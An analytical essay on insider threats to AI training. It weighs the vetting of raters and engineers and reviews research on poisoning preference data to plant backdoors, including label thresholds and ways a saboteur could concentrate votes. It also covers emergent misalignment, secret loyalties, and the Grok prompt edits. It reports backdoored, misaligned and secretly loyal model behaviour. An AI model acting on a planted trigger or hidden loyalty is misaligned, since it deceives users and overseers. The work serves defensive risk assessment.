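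A rater's demographic group is a poor guide to that person's judgments, however. In the same study, raters within each group agreed with one another only modestly, scoring between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments of everyday scenarios, with ten people judging each, and found that raters favored a given trait at consistent rates across nationality, age and gender. Groups can have the same average while their members disagree, and the strongest predictors in Sap and colleagues' study were beliefs, which a form asking for age and nationality would not capture. Given these findings, a company can expect honest disagreement on contested subjects and has little reason to use demographic group to select trustworthy raters.

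### When dissent looks like unreliability

Researchers who work with training data often use "reliability" in another sense, to mean how closely a rater agrees with other raters. This measure is reasonable for counting the cars in a photograph, but when raters judge whether a joke is cruel, it flags people with minority opinions as unreliable.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters for removing spammers, meaning people who answer carelessly or dishonestly to get paid. They used two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had judged the same 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 people, 40 of them spammers, had answered 16 questions about their experience of online piecework. The filters often removed honest dissenters instead. Once it had removed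 more than about 5% of raters, every filter moved the average answer further from that of the honest group. On the piecework survey, no filter separated spammers from honest raters more accurately than treating everyone as honest.

The filters failed partly because they were designed for spammers who answer at random. Most of the real spammers looked much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. If most items are harmless, someone who clicks "not harmful" every time will agree with the majority more often than a careful rater with unusual views. A rater who uses a chatbot might also agree with the majority often, if the chatbot's answers are close to the consensus.

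A company that removes annotators who disagree with the majority narrows what its model can learn. The reward model is trained only on the comparisons that remain, so a contested question looks settled in its data, and training pushes the main model more strongly toward the majority's answer. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the pool of annotators is often small to begin with and sometimes consists of the company's own staff.

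Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling disagreement and found that keeping every rating cut toxicity by 0.24 on their scale, against 0.16 for majority voting and 0.04 for using only answers on which all raters agreed. The 0.04 may partly reflect a shortage of data, since raters agreed on so few answers. It is fairer to compare averaging the ratings with using one rater's verdict, because both leave a single rating per answer. Averaging cut toxicity by 0.23 and using one verdict cut it by 0.15, so including the other raters' views seems to have helped.

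*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a method that can separate carelessness from dissent. It estimates a separate correct answer for each group of raters and judges each person against their own group. In simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority, its estimates of competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method. The simulations favored the new method because they assumed that all honest members of a group agree. The method also requires knowing which group each rater belongs to. A company could infer groups from rating patterns, but if it asks raters about their politics or religion, a less scrupulous manager could use the answers to select raters on that basis.

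Hiring a varied group of people is not enough if the answers they judge are all alike. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only about 15% of the sets included one that leaned toward traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised the share to 60%.

A company does not have to give every rater's opinion equal weight. It may decide that raters who see nothing wrong with racist posts should not set its model's standard for racism. But that is a decision about what the model should value, so the company should state it in the guideline, where others can read and dispute it, rather than hide it in personnel records by calling those raters unreliable.

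### Political selection, and who vets the vetters

Employers sometimes confuse reliability with agreement. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction telling Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Fortune, 2025). Skipping approval made the employee unreliable, but Babuschkin's mention of OpenAI and culture was a complaint about the employee's values. That complaint is odd because the change protected Musk.

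xAI's instructions to raters were political as well. It told the people who evaluate Grok's answers to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to a Business Insider investigation that Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, describes. This did not exclude anyone for their politics. But a rater who didn't regard those things as faults would have had to choose between conscience and guideline, and a company that kept only raters who scored well against the guideline would gradually lose such people.

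China's rules for labeling AI training data include political requirements. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a Georgetown University research center's translation of the draft standard, "safety" includes censoring content that criticizes Communist Party rule. The final version, listed as State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), took effect that November and sets requirements for how labelers are trained in safety and assigned tasks. A labeler can apply the rule without believing in it, so formally it demands reliable conduct. In practice, a labeler who keeps approving criticism of the Party is making safety errors, which gives an employer grounds to remove him.

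The United States has treated experience in related work as politically suspect. Michigan Public's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'* (2025), an NPR report, describes an internal State Department memo on visas for highly skilled workers. The memo told consular officers to check applicants' résumés and LinkedIn profiles for fact-checking, content moderation and trust-and-safety work, and to pursue a refusal if they found evidence of "censorship". The department would not discuss the memo but said it did not want foreigners coming to the country to work as censors. Carrie DeCell of the Knight First Amendment Institute called the policy "incoherent and unconstitutional". The memo did not single out people who train AI models, but their work overlaps with moderation. When OpenAI hired InstructGPT's raters, it tested their ability to recognize sensitive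 speech, a skill moderators learn on the job.

The outcome of government vetting depends heavily on who applies the standard. *Executive Order 10450* (1953) required federal employees to be reliable, trustworthy and of "complete and unswerving loyalty to the United States", and agencies used it to dismiss gay employees. Clinton's order forbids officials to draw a negative conclusion from sexual orientation alone, but it still leaves the decision to their discretion, and any doubt counts against the applicant. Clearance decisions are often opaque and hard to challenge, according to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials. ClearanceJobs, a trade publication, has warned officials against using clearances to demand loyalty to a supervisor.

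The problem would be worse in a company, where the vetters would report to the executives whose decisions most affect the model. An executive breaks no rule by ordering a harmful change, and if vetting also selected for agreement, it would remove the employees most likely to object. At a minimum, a company would need to write down its criteria, limit them to conduct, and let employees appeal to someone outside the management chain. A judge fills that role in Energy Department cases, but most private employers have no equivalent.

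### The argument for screening

The case for putting people in a given role through nuclear-style screening depends on five premises.

1. One person in the role can do grave harm.
2. Some people in the role would do it.
3. Screening finds enough of them to matter.
4. Its errors and burdens cost less than the harm it prevents.
5. Nothing cheaper works as well.

All five premises must hold for the same role and the same kind of wrongdoing, and it is easy to switch between kinds without noticing. Someone might support the first premise with a paid saboteur, the second with careless raters and the third with drug tests. All three claims could be true, but drug tests don't find saboteurs. The third premise also can't be taken for granted. In RUSI's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, personnel security specialist Paul Martin complains that some guides contain long lists of warning signs based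 on "little more than guesswork".

A simple calculation shows how the premises interact. Leaving aside anyone whom the prospect of screening would deter, the expected benefit of screening one person is

benefit = b × s × H

where b is the base rate (the share of people in the role who would do the harm), s is the sensitivity (the share of those people whom the screen catches) and H is the cost of the harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one engineer in 10,000 would sabotage a model, that screening catches half of such people, and that the damage would be $100 million. Screening is then worth up to $5,000 per engineer, and that sum has to cover the harm done to innocent people it rejects. If a second engineer's review would stop nine attempts in ten anyway, the figure falls to $500. For a rater who could do $100,000 of damage before anyone noticed, the same assumptions give $5 without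 any review of the work, less than the price of an ordinary background check.

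## What one annotator can do to a model

The first premise of the case for screening is that one person can do grave harm. Researchers can test this for raters by falsifying some of the labels in a set of comparisons, as a dishonest rater might, then training a model on the result and measuring how its behavior changes. They call this data poisoning.

A saboteur must poison a large share of the training data to make a model generally worse, but much less to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a code word. The model behaves normally the rest of the time.

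### From a false label to the main model

False labels affect a model through its reward model. If three in four raters prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model will score A about 1.1 points higher. Suppose one of 40 raters always votes for B and the company assigns comparisons at random. He casts 2.5% of the votes, which lowers A's share from 75% to 73% and its lead to about 1.0, so the reward model still favors A. He would have to cast more than a third of all the votes to make B win.

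He can have more influence if he chooses what to work on, as Anthropic's raters could in 2022, when they wrote their own prompts and then judged the answers. Suppose he has 1,000 comparisons to give, and everyone else together produces 2,000 on some topic, with A-type answers winning three quarters of the time. If he uses all of his on that topic and always picks the B-type answer, the votes split evenly, 1,500 to 1,500.

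A backdoor is the extreme case of this concentration. If nobody else's prompts contain the trigger, the saboteur supplies every comparison that contains it, so no honest label directly contradicts his. Honest labels still work against him indirectly, because they train the reward model to give harmful answers low scores in general, and it has to learn his trigger as an exception.

The false preference then has to pass into the main model through reinforcement learning, over which the rater has no direct control. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give the standard formula for where this process would end if it ran to perfection. For two answers to the same prompt, it implies

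new odds of B over A = old odds × e^(g/τ)

where g is B's score minus A's and τ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. Suppose that B is a harmful answer, that the model initially gives it once in 1,000 tries, and that τ is 0.1. If the corrupted reward model scores B higher by 0.2, its frequency rises to 0.7%. If the lead is 1, it rises to about 96%. A weak false preference therefore leaves almost no trace, while a strong one takes over.

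Real training is far from perfect, which weakens the effect further. The reward model can only reward answers that the main model writes, so if the main model never writes a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger, the high score that answer would get never affects training. Prompts with the trigger may also be rare at this stage, which leaves few chances for the main model to learn the behavior.

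### The first experiments

The best-known test is *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). Rando and Tramèr imagined a saboteur doing the same job as Anthropic's raters, and simulated him by altering the harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had published. The saboteur wanted a model that would comply with any harmful request if the prompt contained his trigger. The researchers trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

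Falsifying only 0.5% of the labels, or 212 comparisons, cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer of two answers from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall noticeably, so a routine test would have missed the corruption.

Getting the backdoor into the finished model took about ten times as many false labels, or 5% of the total. A rate of 3% was enough if reinforcement learning went through the prompts twice, but the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough if the saboteur kept to a single topic, but then the backdoor hardly extended to other topics. The two model sizes were equally vulnerable.

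The formula helps explain the difference. An accuracy of 44% is slightly worse than chance, so with 0.5% poisoned data the reward model did not strongly favor harmful answers. As the share of poisoned data grew, the reward model became more confident in its mistakes. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that this kind of training tolerates false labels because it has to tolerate honest disagreement.

The set-up favored the saboteur by assuming that nobody checked the labels and that the company reused his prompts, including the trigger, for reinforcement learning. But the answers in Anthropic's data came from other models, so he could not tailor his prompts to the weaknesses of the model he was attacking.

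Many raters can't write prompts. Kusaka and colleagues consider someone who can only set the labels "arguably the most realistic" attacker. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested such an attack by trying to make a 7-billion-parameter model's answers longer. Length matters because companies charge for output by the token, a word or piece of a word. An algorithm searched the whole dataset and flipped the 5% of labels most useful for lengthening answers. The poisoned model gave longer answers than a clean one on 73% of prompts, and the average length rose from 63 tokens to 86.

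A rater sees only the comparisons on his screen and cannot search the whole dataset. His position is closer to the researchers' cruder method, which flipped the same number of labels but picked them at random from the pairs where the longer answer had lost. Answers were then longer on 57% of prompts, and the average length rose to 74 tokens. The share of harmful answers also rose, from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% when the algorithm chose the labels. A real rater's attempt would probably be both weaker and easier to notice than the algorithm's.

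*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied a more powerful attacker, who adds whole comparisons, answers included, to a public dataset. This attacker is more like a dishonest data supplier than a paid rater, and wants to make a model speak well or badly of a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. The planted comparisons amounted to 1% to 5% of the original data and also contaminated the examples that the model first learned to imitate. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the main model 11 billion.

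By the researchers' standard, 18 of 24 attempts succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, at least 95% of the finished model's replies mentioned the subject favorably. However, developers would notice and reject a model that praises Coca-Cola in reply to nearly every question.

This experiment also measured the conditions under which a planted preference spread to the main model. With one exception, the attack worked only if the reward model preferred the planted kind of answer to a good honest one at least 83% of the time. It always worked if more than 5.3% of the main model's answers were already of the planted kind before the reward model was used. The training method explains the second figure. The main model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, then learned from the one that scored highest. If 5.3% of answers are of the planted kind, a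 batch of 32 contains at least one about 83% of the time. If only one answer in 1,000 is, the figure falls to 3%, and the reward model rarely has a planted answer to score.

### Training without a reward model

Since 2023 many developers have used direct preference optimization, which works without a separate reward model. It trains the main model directly on each comparison, making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The main model no longer has to generate a harmful answer by chance during training, because a poisoned comparison already contains one. Poisoning should therefore be more effective, and in one respect it is.

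Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, planted the same kind of backdoor as Rando and Tramèr, using the same Anthropic data and three 7-billion-parameter models. They had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, Llama 2's answers scored 3.4 after five passes through the data. But the researchers had chosen which comparisons to poison with the help of a model already trained on the clean dataset. When they chose at random, they had to poison 4% of the data to reach the same score, and poisoning 0.5% had no more effect than poisoning 0.1%.

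A rater has no access to a clean dataset. Practicing on a public model would not reliably help him either, because the most damaging comparisons differed from model to model, with almost no overlap between Llama 2 and the other two. The 0.5% figure is better read as a limit on what an unusually well-informed insider could achieve. For an ordinary rater, the threshold barely changed between 2023 and 2024.

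Without a trigger, the saboteur had to poison far more of the data. Poisoning 25% of the data with well-chosen comparisons had about the same effect as poisoning 50% at random. This matches the voting example, where a saboteur who faces honest votes on every question needs a large share of the votes.

Later work did change the picture of how much models differ in their vulnerability to poisoning. *PoisonBench*, by Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), covers 22 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, most of them trained by direct preference optimization. In one test the researchers poisoned 3% of the data so that a trigger would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. The trigger made such mentions more frequent by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen 2.5 family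 the effect grew from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 in one with 14 billion parameters, whereas the larger of two Yi models was more resistant than the smaller.

In a second test they reversed labels on 5% of another dataset to damage one quality at a time. When the trigger was present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, on a scale where typical clean models scored in the low 60s. Honesty never fell by more than 12 points. Mercor's contractors often don't know which model their labels will train, and a saboteur in that position could not predict whether his labels would have any effect.

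### A share of the data or a fixed number

These thresholds are all percentages, but most come from experiments on datasets of fixed size, in which the share and the number of false labels rise together. Rando and Tramèr's 5%, for example, was about 2,100 comparisons. If their dataset had been ten times larger, the saboteur might have needed 21,000 comparisons or still only 2,100. A company can protect its model by hiring more honest raters only if the number a saboteur needs grows with the dataset.

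Evidence now suggests that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents to poison a model during pre-training, whatever the model's size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents, but not 100, were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model.

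The same pattern held for the demonstrations used in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned some of the examples so that a trigger would undo the refusal. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. This result is more worrying than that of Rando and Tramèr, who found in 2023 that poisoned demonstrations alone did not produce a backdoor for harmful requests in general.

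InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors wrote demonstration answers to about 13,000 prompts, an average of 325 each, which is more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in pre-training. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, since they come from different phases of training and involve different kinds of backdoor. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, and they did not test whether one would survive the full training of a commercial model.

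It is less clear whether the result carries over to preference labels. A poisoned document or demonstration gives the model the text to imitate, often hundreds of tokens of it, while a label only records which of two answers the annotator preferred. A label may also reach the model only through a reward model, with the losses described above. Honest comparisons can counteract false ones, because they reward the qualities that the false ones penalize.

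Theory supports this last point. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derived bounds on how many false comparisons an attacker must add to make a model behave in a chosen way. The bounds depend on the size of the existing dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) summarizes the relationship as linear, so doubling the number of honest comparisons doubles the number of false ones required. But this theory assumes the attacker wants to control the model's behavior as a whole. A narrow backdoor conflicts with much less of the honest data, so it might need fewer false comparisons.

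The experiments only hint at whether the share of poisoned data matters more than the amount. When Rando and Tramèr trained a model on data with 3% poison twice, the backdoor was weaker than after one pass at 5%, although the model had met more poisoned prompts in total. They concluded that the share matters more, but repeating the same prompts isn't the same as adding new ones. Baumgärtner and colleagues' results mildly suggest the opposite. They added 2,000 false comparisons to a dataset of 44,000 and 3,500 to one of 349,000, and most attempts succeeded on both, though the share was almost five times smaller in the second. None of these experiments ran a proper test, which would hold the number of false labels constant, keep adding honest ones and train the model all the way through.

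Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 600 poisoned examples, in which a user with a particular name got obsolete nineteenth-century names for birds. The model then adopted a nineteenth-century manner in about 8% of its replies to that user on other subjects. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, in which other users got current bird names, the rate rose to 72%. In another experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect by themselves, but with 100,000 clean ones added, the model answered most prompts from the named user in German.

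Their explanation is that clean data supplies a contrast. In the poisoned examples the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the odd behavior, and it tends to blame the task. Clean examples show the same task without the odd behavior, which leaves the trigger as the culprit. The researchers express this in a simple model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm))

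L is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1. There are n poisoned and m clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is to train the model to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. As m grows, the last term approaches zero and L approaches 1 / (1 + c/n), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data raises L above about 0.06.

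The models were small and learned from demonstrations rather than preference labels. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data closely to strengthen the backdoor much, and replacing it with general instructions weakened or removed the backdoor. Even so, the result suggests that honest work does not always dilute dishonest work. A company could train a test model on one contractor's output, see nothing unusual, and still get a backdoor after mixing that output with everyone else's.

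### What one rater's share amounts to

Suppose every rater judges 1,000 comparisons. One rater among 40 then supplies 2.5% of the 40,000 labels, and one among 4,000 supplies 0.025% of four million. At five minutes per comparison, a rater completes about 100 in a working day, so 250 comparisons take less than three days and 1,000 take about ten.

The table compares one such rater's output with Rando and Tramèr's percentages and with the 250 documents from pre-training. It assumes he falsifies every rating he gives and nobody notices.

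| What the saboteur needs | One of 40 raters (2.5%) | One of 4,000 raters (0.025%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of labels, to corrupt the reward model | Has five times enough | Has a twentieth of it |
| 3%, for a backdoor on one topic to survive full training | Falls slightly short | Has less than a hundredth |
| 5%, for a backdoor on any topic to survive full training | Has half | Has one part in 200 |
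| 250 examples, if a fixed number is enough | Has four times enough | Has four times enough |

One person on a team of 40 can come close to supplying 5% of the comparisons. Anthropic's twenty most prolific raters each supplied about 4%, which is above the threshold for a single topic. Two average members of a 40-person team could reach 5% together, while on a team of 4,000 it would take 200 people.

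Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fitted curves to the relation between the share of poisoned data and the frequency of the planted mentions. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the subject Tesla, each additional percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency by about four. According to the curve, the clean model mentions Tesla in 0.06% of answers. A poison share of 2.5% raises this to about 2%, while a share of 0.025% leaves it practically unchanged. Fu and colleagues take their curves as a sign that even a small amount of poison can change a model dramatically, but the curves suggest that very small shares have little effect.

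If a fixed number is enough, the larger team is instead the more dangerous one, because any of its 4,000 members could do the damage alone. At the previous section's purely illustrative rate of one willing saboteur in 10,000 people, the chance that a team includes at least one is 0.4% with 40 members and 33% with 4,000. However, the figure of 250 comes from another phase of training. If the fixed number for preference labels were closer to the 2,100 in Rando and Tramèr's full backdoor, a rater with 1,000 comparisons would fall short on either team.

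Current projects fall between the two. Katya's first project for Mercor had several hundred people. If there were 400 and they contributed equally, each supplied 0.25%, half of what it took to corrupt a reward model. But much of today's work is writing rubrics, which these experiments didn't cover. A dishonest rubric would affect every answer the model gave to the task it was written for, with no other raters' votes to offset it. Its direct effect would probably be confined to that task and similar ones.

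How grave the harm would be depends on who knows the trigger. A backdoor that removes a model's refusals is useful mainly to the saboteur and anyone he tells, and people regularly find other ways around refusals, as Rando and Tramèr note. Hidden favoritism toward a company or a politician could reach every user whose question set it off. That harm would be graver, but a lone rater is less likely to cause it, because a trigger that appears in ordinary questions also appears in honest raters' work.

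### Careless and fraudulent work

In all of these experiments, a researcher played the saboteur by editing a dataset. The experiments measure what a malicious rater could do, but not how often paid raters have tried it.

Careless and fraudulent work, by contrast, is well documented. In the two datasets that Fleisig and colleagues used to test spam filters, 15% and 19% of the raters were spammers. If 15% of raters click at random on a question where three quarters of the others prefer A, A's share falls from 75% to 71%, and the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B falls from 1.1 to 0.9. That is about twice the damage done by the one rater in 40 who always votes for B, but the model still scores A, the right answer, higher. Random errors mostly cost a company money, because it needs more labels to get an equally clear signal.

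Errors that many raters share are more harmful than those of a lone saboteur, since there may be no majority of sound ratings to outvote them. Anthropic's raters meant no harm when they rewarded dead web links, but together they trained the reward model to favor invented sources.

Raters who cheat independently can all introduce the same error if they use the same chatbot. If a tenth of the raters paste their tasks into a chatbot that always picks B, the gap falls from 1.1 to 0.7, as it would if one person cast all those votes.

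## What one member of the fine-tuning staff or red team can do

A rater who wants to change a model has to outvote the other raters or find a topic few of them work on. Fine-tuning staff don't have to do either, because they choose whole datasets and the proportions to mix them in, write the instructions for the model that grades answers, and edit the standing instructions.

Raters can change g, a favored answer's lead in the reward, only through large numbers of votes, but an engineer can change it with one line in the grader's instructions. Suppose a model recommends a certain company's product in 1% of relevant answers, the drift penalty τ is again 0.1, and the new line makes those answers score 0.5 higher. By the reinforcement learning formula in the previous section, the share would rise to about 60% if training fully optimized the model. Real training falls short of that, but nobody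 else's votes would offset the change.

A change to the data or the reward affects users only after the company has trained, tested and released a new model, but an edit to the standing instructions affects them as soon as it goes live. The company can withdraw such an edit immediately. Review by a colleague limits the damage in both cases if the person who writes a change can't also approve it or bypass the reviewer. xAI has said that its review of Grok's instructions failed twice in 2025.

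### Two edits to Grok

The first was the February instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Users could read Grok's instructions, and *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that several spotted the new line and posted about it. xAI then removed it at once, so it was live only briefly. According to eWeek, Babuschkin said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help, and that code reviewers missed it. He had also said that the employee asked nobody for confirmation. Reviewers could have missed the change even though the employee asked nobody to confirm it, if xAI's reviewers looked at changes without having to approve them.

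Babuschkin said the episode showed the system "working as it should". Publishing the instructions did expose this one, which was written in plain words any user could understand, but it would not have exposed a change to the training data or the reward.

The second edit came in the early hours of May 14, The Decoder (2025) reports. For several hours that Wednesday, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and users noticed because the replies were so out of place. The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said someone had circumvented its review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said the edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

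xAI promised three changes, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish its standing instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every alteration. It would add checks to stop employees from changing them without review. And a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed. None of these measures involves looking into employees' backgrounds.

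Grok's behavior in both cases is well established because many users saw it, and in February they also saw the instruction. But we have only xAI's word that a single employee acted without permission. The company named nobody and did not explain exactly how the May edit had changed the model. Blaming a rogue employee also suits a company whose owner is under suspicion. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people had been asking since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants meddled with its answers for political reasons.

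*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July xAI itself told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and that users complained Grok had shifted to the right. The company didn't call this change unauthorized. Vetting employees would not have prevented it, because the employees who made it were doing their jobs.

### The ByteDance intern

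Employees have also stolen code and model files from AI companies, but theft doesn't change how a model behaves. The best-known accusation of sabotage during training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance dismissed a doctoral intern named Tian in August 2024, then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology.

The other details come mostly from ByteDance. The company claims that Tian tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with the allocation of resources, according to TechNode (2024). Disruptions in training prompted an internal review, which ByteDance says identified him. He repeatedly denied wrongdoing. People Matters' *ByteDance sues intern for $1M over AI sabotage* also reports an allegation that he sat in on the meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault. When Insurance Journal (2024)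 covered the lawsuit, ByteDance declined to comment and Tian had not replied to emails.

According to online rumors, the sabotage affected more than 8,000 processors and caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. Marketing-Interactive reports that ByteDance rejected these claims. In its October statement, which Futurism quotes, the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered" with one team's research but had not affected its commercial products or its large models. A company has good reason to play down such an incident in public, but also to claim its full losses in court. The $1.1 million is therefore a better, though still rough, guide to the damage than the rumors.

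If the allegations are true, even an intern could disrupt a project for weeks, and a background check at hiring would not have revealed a grievance that arose on the job. But the allegations concern training that visibly went wrong, which prompted the investigation. If an engineer slightly altered a reward, the model would train normally and pass most tests, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly a company would notice such a change.

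### How little data changes a model's character

An employee can also damage a model's values by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The 6% is the fairer estimate because those questions weren't picked for their answers.

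OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, again using 6,000 examples for each subject. In one example from their paper, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), they asked the models for ways to make money quickly. The ordinary model suggested freelancing, while a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

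*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) offers an explanation. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including some who give bad advice, such as villains and sarcastic advisers. Training on bad advice strengthens the patterns inside the model that produce these characters, so the model also picks up their other habits. The researchers made GPT-4o misbehave by strengthening one of these patterns directly, and reduced the misbehavior of the fine-tuned models by weakening it.

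They also measured how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment. In datasets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice (1,500 examples) was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. One rater among 40 supplies 2.5% of the data, a tenth of the lower threshold, whereas the employee who picks the dataset controls all of it.

A badly designed reward had the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons step by step before answering, with a grader instructed to reward wrong answers. The model became misaligned on other subjects too, although its training data contained no bad answers to copy. Whoever writes a grader's instructions can therefore change a model's general character without editing the training data.

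Later replications suggest the effect is real but inconsistent. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open models (ones anyone can download) in two separate runs on 5,400 code examples. Only two models, both very large, became misaligned both times, and three more did so once. The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

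Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 datasets. They scored the change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible), and the models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The two newest models changed least. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and how much it changed. The 0.001 average may not mean that the model was robust, because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual design. They also found that the eight questions from 2025 can miss a change. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those questions on average, yet had become measurably more discriminatory.

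Deliberate sabotage of this kind would be crude. A model that recommends bank robbery is likely to fail its safety tests, and Wang and colleagues repaired one almost completely with 120 examples of good code. Carelessness is a more plausible cause, for example if an employee buys a cheap dataset full of wrong medical answers. Reading the data beforehand may not reveal the problem, since harmful data can pass safety screening. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), leading models did little better than chance at predicting which datasets would misalign a model.

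### Hidden loyalties

A more capable saboteur would want a model that seems normal but secretly serves someone. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that someone deliberately gives a model, without disclosing it, to advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a founder, a political faction or a foreign government. A model with a broad loyalty would use its own judgment about when and how to help that actor, unlike a model with a simple backdoor. It might, for example, leave an awkward study out of a summary for a minister.

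The strongest reason to take this risk seriously is that an insider could control the training data, the reward and some of the tests, while the resulting behavior could be too rare for other testers to find. If a secret loyalty appeared in one test conversation in 10,000, a tester who ran 1,000 conversations would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, point out that simple secret loyalties that evade outside testing already exist in open models. They add that a leading model in public use turned out to consult one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This may have been unintended, so it doesn't prove a secret loyalty, but it shows that a released model can favor one person.

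The main argument against this is that a loyalty is hard to make both useful and undetectable. One that appears only in narrow circumstances is easy to hide but achieves little, while a broad one would appear more often and needs many varied training examples, which colleagues might read. If a model that holds ten million conversations a day displayed the loyalty in one of every 10,000, it would do so 1,000 times a day, and the loyalty would stay secret only if each instance looked innocent. Later training by other employees might also weaken it.

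The experimental evidence is mixed. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to favor one politician in narrow circumstances. Testers who didn't know whom to look for failed to find the loyalty, but a check of the training data flagged suspicious examples, and the loyal behavior was unreliable outside conversations like those in training. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do.

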